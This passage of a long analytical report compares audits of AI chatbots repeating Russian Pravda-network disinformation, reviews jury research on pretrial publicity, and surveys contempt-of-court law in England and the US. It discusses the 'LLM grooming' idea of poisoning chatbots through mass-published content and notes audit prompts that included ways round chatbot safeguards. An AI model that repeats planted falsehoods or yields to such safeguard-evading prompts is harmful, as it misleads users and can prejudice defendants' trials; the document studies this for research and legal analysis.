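In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. Axios first carried the finding in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and it became the standard evidence that grooming works. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a test on 22 April 2025 and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They concluded that there was little evidence of grooming and that data voids explained most of what they saw.

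Part of the gap comes from the prompts. NewsGuard tested every chatbot on 15 false claims, using three prompts for each: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated the claim. NewsGuard didn't break the total down by prompt style, so a large share could have come from the 150 requests for misinformation, but certainly not all of it did. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine had never banned the app, and four treated a staged video as real when asked a neutral question.

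Alyukov and colleagues ran 13 prompts several times each on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories that nobody had debunked. The test was therefore fairly demanding, so the easier questions can't explain the whole difference.

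How the studies counted misinformation matters at least as much. NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. In their study, thirty answers linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, and about a third of those presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports". An answer like that about an invented allegation could do real damage to a defendant, so the 5% figure probably understates the problem for people accused of crimes. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation together with claims they repeated. NewsGuard's published rules put clear debunkings in a separate category, so the criticism seems fair for answers with a caveat but less fair for the rest. NewsGuard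 also tested six chatbots that the other study left out and didn't publish results for each one, so readers can't calculate its rate for the four chatbots that both studies tested.

Studies also differ in how they count refusals. NewsGuard's 2025 audit put non-responses, 18% of the total, in a separate category. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Alyukov and colleagues' rule would have counted those refusals as not supporting the claims.

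Alyukov and colleagues have the better argument about the cause, at least for what assistants retrieve. If grooming had worked broadly, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts, but 14 of the 34 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions, 20 came from the researchers' own obscure ones, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. Still, a network that republishes millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not anyone targets them, and the researchers concede that they can't entirely rule out deliberate targeting. Neither study separated training from retrieval. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the assistant found it in a search, while an answer without a link could come from either source. Grooming through training data therefore remains neither proven nor disproved.

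The later audits fit the retrieval explanation fairly well. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and linked the rise to the chatbots' adoption of live web search. In January 2026 the rate was more than 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used ten false claims about topics in the news and didn't repeat the Pravda test, so its result and the 33% from March 2025 don't show a trend.

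Results for a single product can also change quickly. Claude had repeated the least false information in each of NewsGuard's seven previous audits, but in April 2026 Marchl and colleagues found that it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of 20 ordinary prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated sources each time. Three answers are too few to establish a decline. One claim was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a fake video with its logo. In the July test by NPR and NewsGuard, Meta AI still presented the report as real and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

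NPR counted that answer as a failure. To count as a debunking, an answer had to be right at the start, in the body and in its conclusion. The six chatbots met that standard about three-quarters of the time on 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. NPR also checked how often each tool failed to challenge the claim at all. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Most other audits don't provide this comparison, which people need when deciding whether to ask an assistant about a rumour. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, which may be true, but questions about a little-known defendant are also rare.

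None of these studies tested claims about a pending court case. Guerra and colleagues deliberately avoided living people and sensitive events, and the audits mostly used claims about wars and governments. The closest match is a claim in NewsGuard's 2025 set that French police had accused a Ukrainian defence official of stealing $46 million. Researchers could test this directly, without planting anything, by asking assistants about existing rumours about a case and comparing the answers with the court record.

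## What publicity before a trial does to jurors

Pretrial publicity is the coverage and online talk about a case that potential jurors may see before the trial. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, and their experiments generally find that slanted coverage moves verdicts somewhat in the direction of the slant. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect remains in a real trial. Nearly all of this work concerns newspaper articles and television reports. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI assistant's answer about a case changes a juror's verdict, so any estimate of that effect relies on research about older media.

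### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit people to serve as mock jurors and randomly assign them to read different news coverage. One group reads articles that damage the defendant, such as ones that mention a confession or a criminal record. Another reads neutral reports or stories about an unrelated crime. Later, everyone reads or watches the same trial and gives a verdict, either alone or after discussing the case as a jury. Because participants were assigned at random, a large enough difference in verdicts probably comes from the coverage.

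*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011), a dissertation that reviews these experiments, describes an unusually realistic early example. Padawer-Singer and Barton (1975) drew 12-person juries from New York's actual jury pools. Half of the juries read a news story saying that the defendant had confessed and had a criminal record. All of the juries listened to a recorded trial in a courtroom and then deliberated. In the first of two experiments, many juries could not agree on a verdict. In the second, which allowed more time, the juries that had read the story convicted more often than the others.

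Many later researchers gave students a written transcript instead of a trial. Participants who read about a confession and are then asked for a verdict may also guess which verdict the researchers expect and give it. Pearce (2008), in *Negative Pretrial Publicity and Juror Verdicts*, tested this explanation in two studies of students, with 172 in the first and 192 in the second, where he varied the hints about the study's purpose. Neither the hints nor the damaging articles made a significant difference, so Pearce found no support for the guessing explanation but also had no publicity effect to explain.

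### How large the effect is

In 1999, Nancy Steblay and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of many studies. Across 44 tests with 5,755 participants, they found an average correlation of 0.16 between exposure to negative coverage and judging the defendant guilty. Hoetger and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion in 2022.

Locatelli and two co-authors drew on 99 studies, some unpublished. The average effect was 0.323 when participants judged guilt before hearing any trial evidence and 0.163 when they judged it afterwards. Trial evidence seems to roughly halve the effect, though the two averages come from partly different studies. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, combined 98 effects and found that unfavourable articles raise perceptions of guilt and favourable ones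 lower them.

Suppose 100 mock jurors judge a trial after reading damaging coverage, another 100 judge the same trial without it, and half of all 200 vote guilty. A correlation of 0.16 then means that about 58% of those who read the coverage vote guilty, against 42% of the others. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no verdict, the gap between conviction rates is 2r√(p(1 − p)), where r is the correlation and p is the overall share of guilty votes. Here that is 2 × 0.16 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points.

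The gap shrinks when the evidence strongly favors one side. If 90% of the mock jurors vote guilty overall, the same correlation gives a gap of just under 10 points, or roughly 95% against 85%. The conversion also assumes that every study behind the pooled figure recorded a simple verdict, although some used ratings of guilt on a scale. It can't show how many of the extra guilty votes are wrong.

A jury could magnify the gap between jurors who read damaging coverage and jurors who didn't. Kalven and Zeisel found in 1966 that the side with a majority at the start of deliberation won in over 90% of trials. If 12 jurors vote independently and each has a 58% chance of voting guilty, about 61% of juries start with a guilty majority. If each has a 42% chance, about 20% do. This comparison is extreme because it assumes that everyone on one jury read the coverage and nobody on the other did. Mock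 juries don't reliably show such a jump, and in Locatelli's analysis deliberation didn't significantly change the size of the effect.

Results vary widely between studies. Locatelli estimates that the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.222 to 0.550, so it isn't surprising when a single experiment finds no effect or even a reversed one. Effects were largest when the trial evidence was of moderate strength, and larger for homicide than for sex offences and non-violent crimes. They were smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in real courtrooms.

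### Coverage that helps the defendant

Real coverage of serious crime mostly hurts the defendant. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a study of death-penalty cases in which the publicity was highly negative and sensational. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (2020), Ruva and Coy tested publicity both for and against the defendant with 495 students on 96 mock juries.

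Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* used footage from the Californian trial of Debra Cummings, a babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy in her care. Some participants read six anti-prosecution articles describing the parents' criminal past and lack of concern about the baby's injuries. Others read that another child had died in the babysitter's care, and the rest read unrelated crime stories. All participants returned a week later, watched a 21-minute version of the trial and deliberated for 25 minutes in groups of four to six.

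University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors' Ability to Prove Guilt* reports that juries whose members had all read the articles against the prosecution acquitted every time, while those whose members had all read the articles against the defendant convicted 38% of the time. With 16 juries of each kind, 38% is only about six convictions. Both figures need to be compared with the results for juries that had read nothing about the case, and only the juries that had read the articles against the prosecution showed a bias in that comparison.

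Before deliberation, jurors who had read articles against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty. Afterwards, their votes no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing about the case. Ruva and Coy attribute this to a leniency shift, in which discussion reminds jurors of reasonable doubt and of the protection a defendant is owed. Such reminders don't correct a bias in the defendant's favour. On mixed juries, some of that bias spread to jurors who had read only unrelated stories.

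These articles probably worked so well because they offered another culprit. To doubt the case against the babysitter, a juror only had to find it plausible that the parents had killed their son. A campaign for a defendant may therefore be easier than one for a conviction, and where a verdict has to be unanimous, one or two persuaded jurors can prevent it. Rumours that other people arranged Charlie Kirk's killing could work in the same way, whether or not anyone spread them to help Tyler Robinson. An assistant that guards only against calling a defendant guilty would not catch such rumours.

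The result comes from only one case, though, and acquittal was plausible in that case, since Cummings went free after a real retrial in 1994. In four of the six groups, two to four of the 16 juries failed to agree, and longer deliberation might have changed the totals.

### Following a real trial

Judges have often dismissed this research as artificial. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, the judge trusted his own experience over studies "consisting of largely simulated trials", but still moved the trial to Colorado. *Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (Daftary-Kapur, Penrod and colleagues, 2014) addressed this criticism by following a real trial as it unfolded. The defendants were three New York police officers charged over the fatal shooting of Sean Bell the night before his wedding.

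The researchers recruited 115 people in New York and 156 in Boston. Most of the New York group already knew about the case from ordinary news, while very few of the Boston group did. The Boston group read either five or ten newspaper articles that favoured one side. Both groups then worked through summaries of the testimony in six online sessions over ten weeks and gave verdicts. People who had read more articles tended to be more biased.

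In *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) report that 62.8% of Boston participants who read pro-prosecution articles found the officers guilty on at least one count, against 40% of those who read pro-defence articles. In New York, the conviction rates were 72.4% among people who leaned towards the prosecution and 40.6% among those who leaned towards the defence. Both gaps are larger than the 16 points in the worked example, but they are between groups with opposite slants, whereas most of the earlier studies compared hostile coverage with neutral coverage or none.

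The New York result is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't assign people their news and seem to have grouped them by the side they already leaned towards. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who published a response, warned that sceptics could take the result to mean only that people who started out biased stayed biased. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Boston result, because the researchers there decided what people read. The Boston participants were also adults eligible for jury service, which answers part of the complaint about students. But summaries of about half an hour each are far less than a jury hears in weeks of testimony.

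### How coverage changes the evidence

Coverage seems to affect jurors mainly by changing how they understand what they hear later. Jurors build a story out of the first things they learn, and they may give little weight to testimony that doesn't fit it. They also tend to favour one side before the evidence is complete and then read new evidence as supporting that side, which psychologists call predecisional distortion.

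Bias from publicity is most likely to affect jurors when the evidence is ambiguous. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, describe an experiment in which earlier bias affected jurors when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it favoured the prosecution. They expect the evidence in most jury trials to be ambiguous, because strong evidence tends to lead to confessions and cases with weak evidence rarely reach court. In Robinson's case, a juror who already believes him guilty may hear "consistent with" his DNA as a match, while one who doubts the case may hear it as a guess.

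Coverage also affects what jurors think of the people involved. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough found that both friendly and hostile articles changed how credible the defendant seemed and how angry the mock jurors felt. In an experiment by Otto, Penrod and Dexter that Locatelli reviews, people who learned of the defendant's criminal record were more likely to see the defendant as a "typical criminal", which led to more guilty verdicts. Accurate information can therefore prejudice a case even without commentary.

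The kind of detail people remember also matters. Honess, Charman and Levi studied real coverage of an English fraud case and showed people a six-hour re-enactment of the trial. Those who remembered emotional details beforehand, such as the effect on the victims, were more likely to convict, while those who remembered facts, such as the sums involved, were not.

Jurors can also lose track of where they learned something. Ruva and McEvoy, in *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, showed people a murder trial five days after they had read articles about it, then asked which details came from the articles and which from the trial. Readers of slanted coverage attributed some of its details to the trial. In a related experiment that Locatelli describes, mock jurors made more of these mistakes after deliberating, while people who had listed the trial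 facts on their own did not make them. Perhaps one juror mentions a detail from an article and the others assume they missed it in court. Judges can't easily correct this mistake, since a juror who believes a fact came from a witness has no reason to set it aside.

### Do jurors forget?

Courts often assume that early coverage loses its influence as people forget it, an idea known as the fade factor. A judge who accepts this idea may postpone a trial to let publicity die down. Kovera (2002) gives it some support in *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions*, based on her work on coverage of rape cases. She suggests that a delay may reduce the influence of coverage more than jury instructions do, because the coverage should come to mind less readily as time passes.

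People forget names they read in the news. In a 2002 study by Neil Vidmar, participants read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one participant could recall the name, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. But jurors don't need to remember the name, because on the first day in court they see the defendant and hear the name and the charge. These reminders may bring back an impression that the jurors could not have described the week before.

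Experiments that test the delay itself give mixed results. In 1990, Kramer, Kerr and Carroll found that a delay before the trial reduced guilty verdicts among people who had read factual coverage, such as a list of previous convictions, but not among people who had seen emotional coverage. In 1986, Davis found no difference between reading coverage immediately before a trial and reading it a week earlier. Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer gaps, though those studies may well have differed in other ways.

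The interval was longer in the shadow-jury study, where coverage of the Bell shooting began 14 months before the trial. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod take the coverage's lasting influence on New Yorkers as evidence that postponing a trial might not protect a defendant. But the study is a poor test of forgetting, because New Yorkers could keep reading about the case until the trial started.

In the Robinson case, jury selection will start 33 months after the killing, a far longer gap than in any of these experiments. By then, many people in Utah will have forgotten the rumours of the first week, and some will never have heard them. But an assistant that retrieves an old page can repeat those rumours to anyone who looks up the case, so time may protect the trial less than it once did.

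### What judges can do about it

Telling jurors to ignore what they have heard is the simplest remedy, but it mostly fails in experiments, and firmer wording can make matters worse. When Locatelli told mock jurors specifically to disregard the publicity because it could be unreliable, those who had read about a confession became more likely to convict. Trying not to think about something may keep it in mind, and some people may resent an order to ignore what they consider relevant.

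Whether jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence seems to depend on the reason for it. In 1997, Kassin and Sommers played mock jurors a taped confession and then told them that the judge had excluded it. Jurors who were told that the police had obtained the tape illegally still used it, while those who were told that it was barely audible reached verdicts much like those of people who had never heard it. Jurors seem fairly willing to discard information that might be wrong, but much less willing to discard information that they think is true but legally off limits. Locatelli's confession result is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction, because her instruction also cited unreliability.

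General education about bias has done no better. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested a video that a federal court in Washington State had developed to reduce jurors' unconscious biases. The researchers assigned 330 students to read either publicity about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, they showed some of the students the video before the trial. Students who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, and the video didn't reduce the difference. The researchers suggest that a video about news coverage might work better, since this one dealt with bias in general.

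Courts also question possible jurors and, more rarely, move the trial. These methods are more promising than instructions because they can keep affected people off the jury. But questioning depends partly on people recognising their own bias, and Palo Alto University's summary of Ruva and Coy's work describes the assumption that they can as faulty. Moving a trial helps less when the coverage is national and available online.

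Judges usually combine several remedies, while most experiments test one at a time. Remedies may work better together, but researchers have rarely tested this, so the poor results for individual remedies don't prove that the combination fails.

### The argument that the effect is overstated

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, thinks researchers have massively overstated the effect of publicity. He argues that people forget most of what they read, that a trial focuses jurors' attention on the evidence, and that experiments leave only days or weeks between publicity and trial, when the real delay is six months to two years. In his view, no flaw is serious on its own, but they all increase the measured effect.

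His best evidence comes from real verdicts. He and William Loges studied federal murder trials and found that cases with heavy publicity and cases with none had equal conviction rates, while cases with a little publicity had the highest. Convicted defendants whose cases had more publicity received longer sentences. Cal State Fullerton reports similar results from a later study of murder and bank-robbery cases in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Detroit.

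Equal conviction rates are evidence against a large effect from publicity, but they don't show that it has no effect. A famous case may attract better lawyers and more careful jury selection, which could offset the harm. Bruschke himself thinks publicity may bring a defendant more resources. Locatelli points out that Bruschke and Loges counted articles without recording whether they were negative, so favourable and hostile coverage could have cancelled each other out.

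Devine and colleagues (2009) found a link between publicity and verdicts in real trials in Indiana. When they grouped the cases by strength of evidence, the link was significant only in those with evidence of moderate strength, which fits the experiments well. But their measure of publicity was also crude, since it relied on judges' reports of whether there had been significant publicity or whether jurors had been removed because of it.

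Bruschke also cites the O. J. Simpson trial as an example of evidence overriding publicity. It is a weak example because Simpson was already famous when he was charged. Brown, Duane and Fraser found that people who had seen more of him in the media were more likely to believe him innocent, apparently because they felt they knew him.

*The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* (Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues, 2016) reports that roughly equal numbers of earlier studies show an effect, no effect or mixed results. Such a count gives a small study that missed an effect the same weight as a large one that found it, which is one reason to prefer a meta-analysis. The paper's own experiment found an effect for positive publicity but none for negative publicity. This fits the jury verdicts in Ruva and Coy's study fairly well, even though Ruva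 is among the researchers who take the effect most seriously.

The average effect is probably real but modest, and too variable to predict what will happen in a particular trial. Bruschke's evidence makes it hard to believe that ordinary coverage decides most verdicts. It doesn't rule out emotional coverage swaying the verdict in a close case, and those are the cases that organised groups are most likely to care about.

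### Civil cases and judge-only trials

Researchers have studied civil cases less than criminal ones. In a 2002 experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, which Locatelli reviews, an instruction to ignore publicity made mock jurors less likely to find the defendant liable, even if they had read no publicity. The instruction therefore seems to have made everyone more cautious without removing the bias. Because civil cases have a lower standard of proof, a small bias could matter more in a close one.

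The officers in the Bell case chose to be tried by a judge, who acquitted them in 2008, so the trial that the "shadow jury" followed had no jury. Judges have training and experience that jurors lack, and in many systems they have to explain their verdicts in writing. But they often see disputed evidence when deciding whether to exclude it, and they read the news too. *Pretrial Publicity’s Effects on Jurors’ and Judges’ Decisions* (2024) discusses how coverage can influence both groups, and Curley and colleagues note that experts are also susceptible to cognitive bias. There is less direct evidence about judges, so it would be unwise to assume that an assistant can be careless about a case just because no jury will hear it.

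### From news coverage to an assistant's answer

The closest work on AI, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), studies bias and persuasion in language models that play jurors, so it can't show how a human juror would respond to a model's answer. An experiment with people would be easy enough to design. For *The devil effect triggered by sexual crimes*, researchers showed people the same short report of a pending German trial under different headlines, one beginning "Sex and children", then asked what they imagined about the offence and what punishment seemed appropriate. The same method would work with an assistant's answer in place of the headline.

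Until someone runs such a study, it is unclear whether an assistant's answer would influence people more or less than an article does. A person who asks an assistant about a case has chosen the subject and probably pays attention to the reply, so a false detail could stick better than one in an article that an experimenter handed over. But that person may also already know a good deal about the case, so one more answer may change little.

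An assistant's answers may also differ from person to person, depending on how each one words the question. Newspaper readers in one town see much the same stories, and lawyers can collect those stories before they question possible jurors. Nobody has a similar collection of what an assistant told each person. Possible jurors might not mention a chatbot if the questionnaire has questions only about "news coverage."

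Most juries would probably contain very few people whose main impression came from an assistant. If 9% of possible jurors get news from chatbots, as Pew found for American adults in 2025, a randomly chosen jury of 12 would include about one on average, and roughly a third of juries would include none. The unanimous acquittals in Ruva and Coy's study came from juries whose members had all read coverage with the same slant, so they are a poor guide here. The study's mixed juries are a closer match, but about half of their members had read one kind of coverage and half another. It remains unknown whether a single juror could spread a bias in the same way.

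A juror who ignores the judge's orders can also question an assistant repeatedly, on any evening of the trial, whereas a newspaper story from the week of the arrest gradually disappears from view. An answer read just after ambiguous testimony could influence how the juror interprets that testimony. Repetition may matter too, since people in the shadow-jury study who read more articles were more biased. It isn't clear whether an assistant's summary of ten articles would bias a juror as much as reading all ten or only as much as reading one.

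Since jurors confuse coverage with testimony, an assistant's answer should make clear which statements come from evidence given in court and which come from elsewhere. Kassin and Sommers' result suggests that a doubtful claim loses more force when people learn why it is unreliable than when they learn only that a court has excluded it. An assistant can give such a reason when one exists, but it shouldn't invent a technical flaw to weaken evidence.

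Showing more than one side may also help. In *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Dickman and Mayes gave mock jurors eight stories over 10 to 12 days and found that a mixture of hostile and favourable ones reduced or eliminated the bias. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone describing a disputed case, provided the second side comes from the defendant's actual response or the evidence. An assistant that tried to balance the charges against Cummings with an unsupported rumour about the parents would have given the reader another culprit, which is what swayed the juries in Ruva and Coy's experiment.

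## Contempt and reporting rules in different countries

What jurors have read about a case may influence them even after a judge tells them to ignore it. Many countries therefore also limit what people may publish about an undecided case, a principle that lawyers call *sub judice* ("under a judge"). The limits differ widely, and a sentence that an American newspaper can print freely could bring a fine in England or Australia. Companies offer the same AI assistants in all of these places, and the main statutes predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

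### The Contempt of Court Act 1981

In England and Wales, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 limits what people may publish while proceedings are active, broadly from when a case formally begins until it ends. Under the Act's strict liability rule, anyone who publishes material that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the case is in contempt, even if they meant no harm and didn't foresee any. A court can impose an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

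In *Attorney General v English* (1982), the House of Lords read "substantial" as excluding only remote risks, which makes that part of the test easier to meet than the word suggests. The requirement that the prejudice be serious protects publishers more. Judges consider how likely the material is to reach potential jurors and how much effect it would still have by the time of the trial. The second consideration relies on the "fade factor", the idea that the effect of publicity weakens over time, for which experiments give only mixed support.

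Criminal proceedings normally become active when police arrest a suspect, though a warrant or summons can make them active earlier. They stay active until an acquittal, a sentence or some other end to the case, so a guilty verdict alone doesn't lift the restriction. An appeal starts a new active period. Civil proceedings become active only when the court arranges a hearing, which may be long after the claimant sues.

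The rule binds everyone who publishes, including police officers and politicians. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, held a consultation in 2012. Part of it, *Publications, Publishers and the New Media*, gives a local radio show as an example of a broadcast the Act covers. During Ian Huntley's murder trial in 2003, the show's presenter described Huntley's testimony as almost "the most unbelievably made up story in the world ever". An assistant could easily make a similar remark if a user asked whether a defendant's account was believable.

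Under the Act, a publisher escapes liability by proving that, after taking all reasonable care, it didn't know and had no reason to suspect that proceedings were active. A distributor, such as a newsagent, can instead prove that it had no reason to suspect what the material contained. The Act also protects fair and accurate reports of public hearings if they are published promptly and in good faith. The Law Commission's *Contempt of court archive* notes that a judge can order publishers to delay these reports under section 4(2).

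Section 5 protects a good-faith discussion of public affairs if the risk to a particular case is "merely incidental" to it. The *English* case concerned a Daily Mail article about the killing of disabled newborns, published while a doctor was on trial over the death of a baby with Down's syndrome. The article didn't mention the trial, and the Lords held that section 5 protected it. An assistant explaining the general law on murder could probably rely on the same defence, but the defence would be much less likely to succeed if the user had asked whether a named defendant was guilty.

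A case under the strict liability rule needs the consent of the Attorney General, a government minister, unless the Attorney General or the court starts it. The Act also keeps an older form of contempt for people who intend to interfere with justice, which can apply before an arrest. It would cover a campaign that plants falsehoods to influence a jury, but investigators would have to identify the people behind it and bring them to court.

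### Southport, July 2024

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three girls and tried to murder others at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police soon announced that they had arrested a 17-year-old born in Cardiff, but didn't release his name, ethnicity or immigration status. Within hours, a false name was circulating online, along with the claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. Channel3 Now, a website that presented itself as a news outlet, published the claim. Police said the next day that the name was wrong.

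Riots began in Southport that evening and spread to other towns. The Law Commission's *Contempt of Court Supplementary Consultation Paper* (2025) records many hundreds of injuries, including 300 to police officers. By 30 August, the disorder had led to 1,280 arrests and 796 charges.

The police held back details in line with their standard practice and the advice of the Crown Prosecution Service. They feared that publicity could expose them to contempt proceedings, make a fair trial impossible or give the defence grounds to ask a judge to stop the case. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the service, later explained that the defence had not yet set out its case, so it might have challenged any of the evidence. No jury heard that evidence, because Rudakubana pleaded guilty in January 2025.

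Crime reporters and media lawyers argued that contempt law had created an information vacuum in which false claims could spread. The Law Commission left open whether more disclosure would have prevented or reduced the violence. Some of the truth was already public, since police had announced that the suspect was born in Cardiff and had rejected the false name. But this didn't address the rumours about his ethnicity and religion, so fuller information might have helped somewhat.

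Even a true correction can harm a trial. The Law Commission accepts that an official statement is less likely to amount to contempt if it answers a false claim that has already spread widely, but warns that correcting the record may "swap one prejudicial effect with another". If police had answered a rumour about terrorism by describing a suspect's history of violence at school, they would have weakened the rumour but given potential jurors a different reason to convict. An assistant that corrects a rumour by listing everything it has found about a suspect could do the same.

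### What the Law Commission recommended

The Law Commission's *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) keeps the test of a substantial risk of serious prejudice but recommends changing when and to whom it applies. Criminal proceedings would be active from when prosecutors or police charge a suspect until the verdict or guilty plea. Whoever brings a contempt case would have to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the publisher was aware of a risk that proceedings were active. At present the publisher has to prove that it had no reason to suspect they were.

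McNamara and Schaefer (2026) write in *Contempt of court* that the later starting point would give the authorities more flexibility to counter misinformation. It would have made little difference in Southport, because the charges followed so soon after the arrest. It would matter more when a suspect remains uncharged for weeks, whether in custody or released. During that time, only people who intended to interfere with justice could be in contempt, under what the Commission calls general contempt, so this would not cover an assistant that repeated a rumour by mistake.

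The Commission rejected a broader public interest defence, including one limited to public safety or national security. Its main reason was that the right to a fair trial is unqualified, so if a fair trial isn't possible, there should be no trial. Police would also find it hard to show that they had published for national security reasons if they couldn't discuss the evidence in open court. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, doubted that anyone could word such a defence to help only deserving publishers.

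The Media Lawyers Association suggested excusing publications that impede justice, perhaps by delaying a trial, without harming the defendant's right to a fair trial. Publishers could rarely apply that distinction beforehand because nobody yet knows what the defence will be, though a court could apply it afterwards. The Law Commission also raised the possibility of allowing more disclosure and having a judge sit without a jury when publicity becomes extreme, but that was outside the scope of its review.

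Police and publishers wanted more certainty about which facts they could release. Hall had proposed a statutory provision that a suspect's name, age and nationality would generally be safe. The Law Commission agreed that these facts, and ethnicity, seldom create a serious risk, but it rejected a fixed list in law. Immigration status, for example, may be harmless in a murder case but central to a trial for an immigration offence. The Law Commission's public announcement, *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws*, adds religion and immigration status to the details that generally create no such risk. The summary is more cautious about both, so a developer who relied only on the announcement might make an assistant too permissive.

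In August 2025, police bodies issued interim guidance that can fill part of the gap. It recommends releasing a suspect's ethnicity and nationality in high-profile cases, for instance when there is a risk to public safety. This will probably do more to prevent unrest like that after the Southport attack than starting contempt restrictions at charge instead of arrest, because officers can follow the guidance in the first hours.

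None of the recommendations is law yet, and until Parliament acts, the restrictions still begin at arrest. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) said in February only that the government was considering the recommendations. Part 2 of the Commission's report will cover procedure, sanctions and appeals, according to the Law Gazette. The Commission had planned to finish it in 2026, but the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) moved it to early 2027, and the Commission's project page, *Contempt of court*, now gives spring 2027 for both Part 2 and a draft Bill.

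The Law Commission did not think the government's plans to curtail jury trials required changes to its recommendations, Crosby (2026) reported in March in *Juryless Trials Won't Alter Law Commission Contempt Rules*. The government has since dropped its plans for juryless trials, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

### The United States: restrain the lawyers, not the press

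American courts protect trials mainly by controlling what happens in and around the courtroom. In 1954, after months of hostile coverage, an Ohio jury convicted Sam Sheppard, a doctor, of murdering his wife. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had failed to protect Sheppard from the publicity. The judge could have limited the number of reporters in court, stopped lawyers, police and witnesses from talking to them, postponed or moved the trial, or isolated the jury. A second jury acquitted Sheppard later in 1966.

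Ten years later, the Court made it very hard for judges to restrain the press directly. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), it struck down an order that barred the media from reporting a man's confession before his trial for the murder of six members of a family in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. Before issuing such an order, a judge must consider how extensive the coverage is, whether other measures would reduce the harm, and whether the order would work. Chief Justice Warren Burger doubted that the Nebraska order would have worked in so small a town, where rumours could do more damage than accurate news. Critics of English law made much the same argument after Southport.

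Lawyers in the United States have less freedom than the press to comment on pending cases. Dominic Gentile, a defence lawyer in Nevada, held a press conference hours after a grand jury indicted his client, and the state bar disciplined him for it. In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), the Supreme Court overturned the discipline because part of Nevada's rule was too vague, but it allowed states to punish lawyers for statements with a "substantial likelihood" of materially prejudicing a case. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.6, which states adapt for their own lawyers, uses this standard.

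Under Rule 3.6, lawyers in a case may generally state the charge, the defendant's identity, what is in the public record and when the next hearing is. The rule's official commentary warns against discussing a confession, test results, a criminal record, a witness's credibility or an opinion on guilt. It also advises lawyers who mention a charge to explain that it is only an accusation. The rule and commentary don't bind AI companies, but they identify the kinds of detail that most need care, including test results such as the disputed DNA evidence in Tyler Robinson's case.

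President Trump's complaint that people "already know the answer" in that case was almost certainly lawful. A British minister who wrote the same about a murder trial in London could face contempt proceedings, but the Attorney General, who serves in the same government, would decide whether to bring them. The Law Commission recommends letting courts review the Attorney General's decisions, partly because of such conflicts of interest.

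American protection for the press may not extend fully to AI assistants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which did not involve pretrial publicity, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other courts agreed, judges would still need a legal basis for restraining an assistant, and a restraint could conflict with users' right to receive information.

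### Suppression orders in Australia and New Zealand

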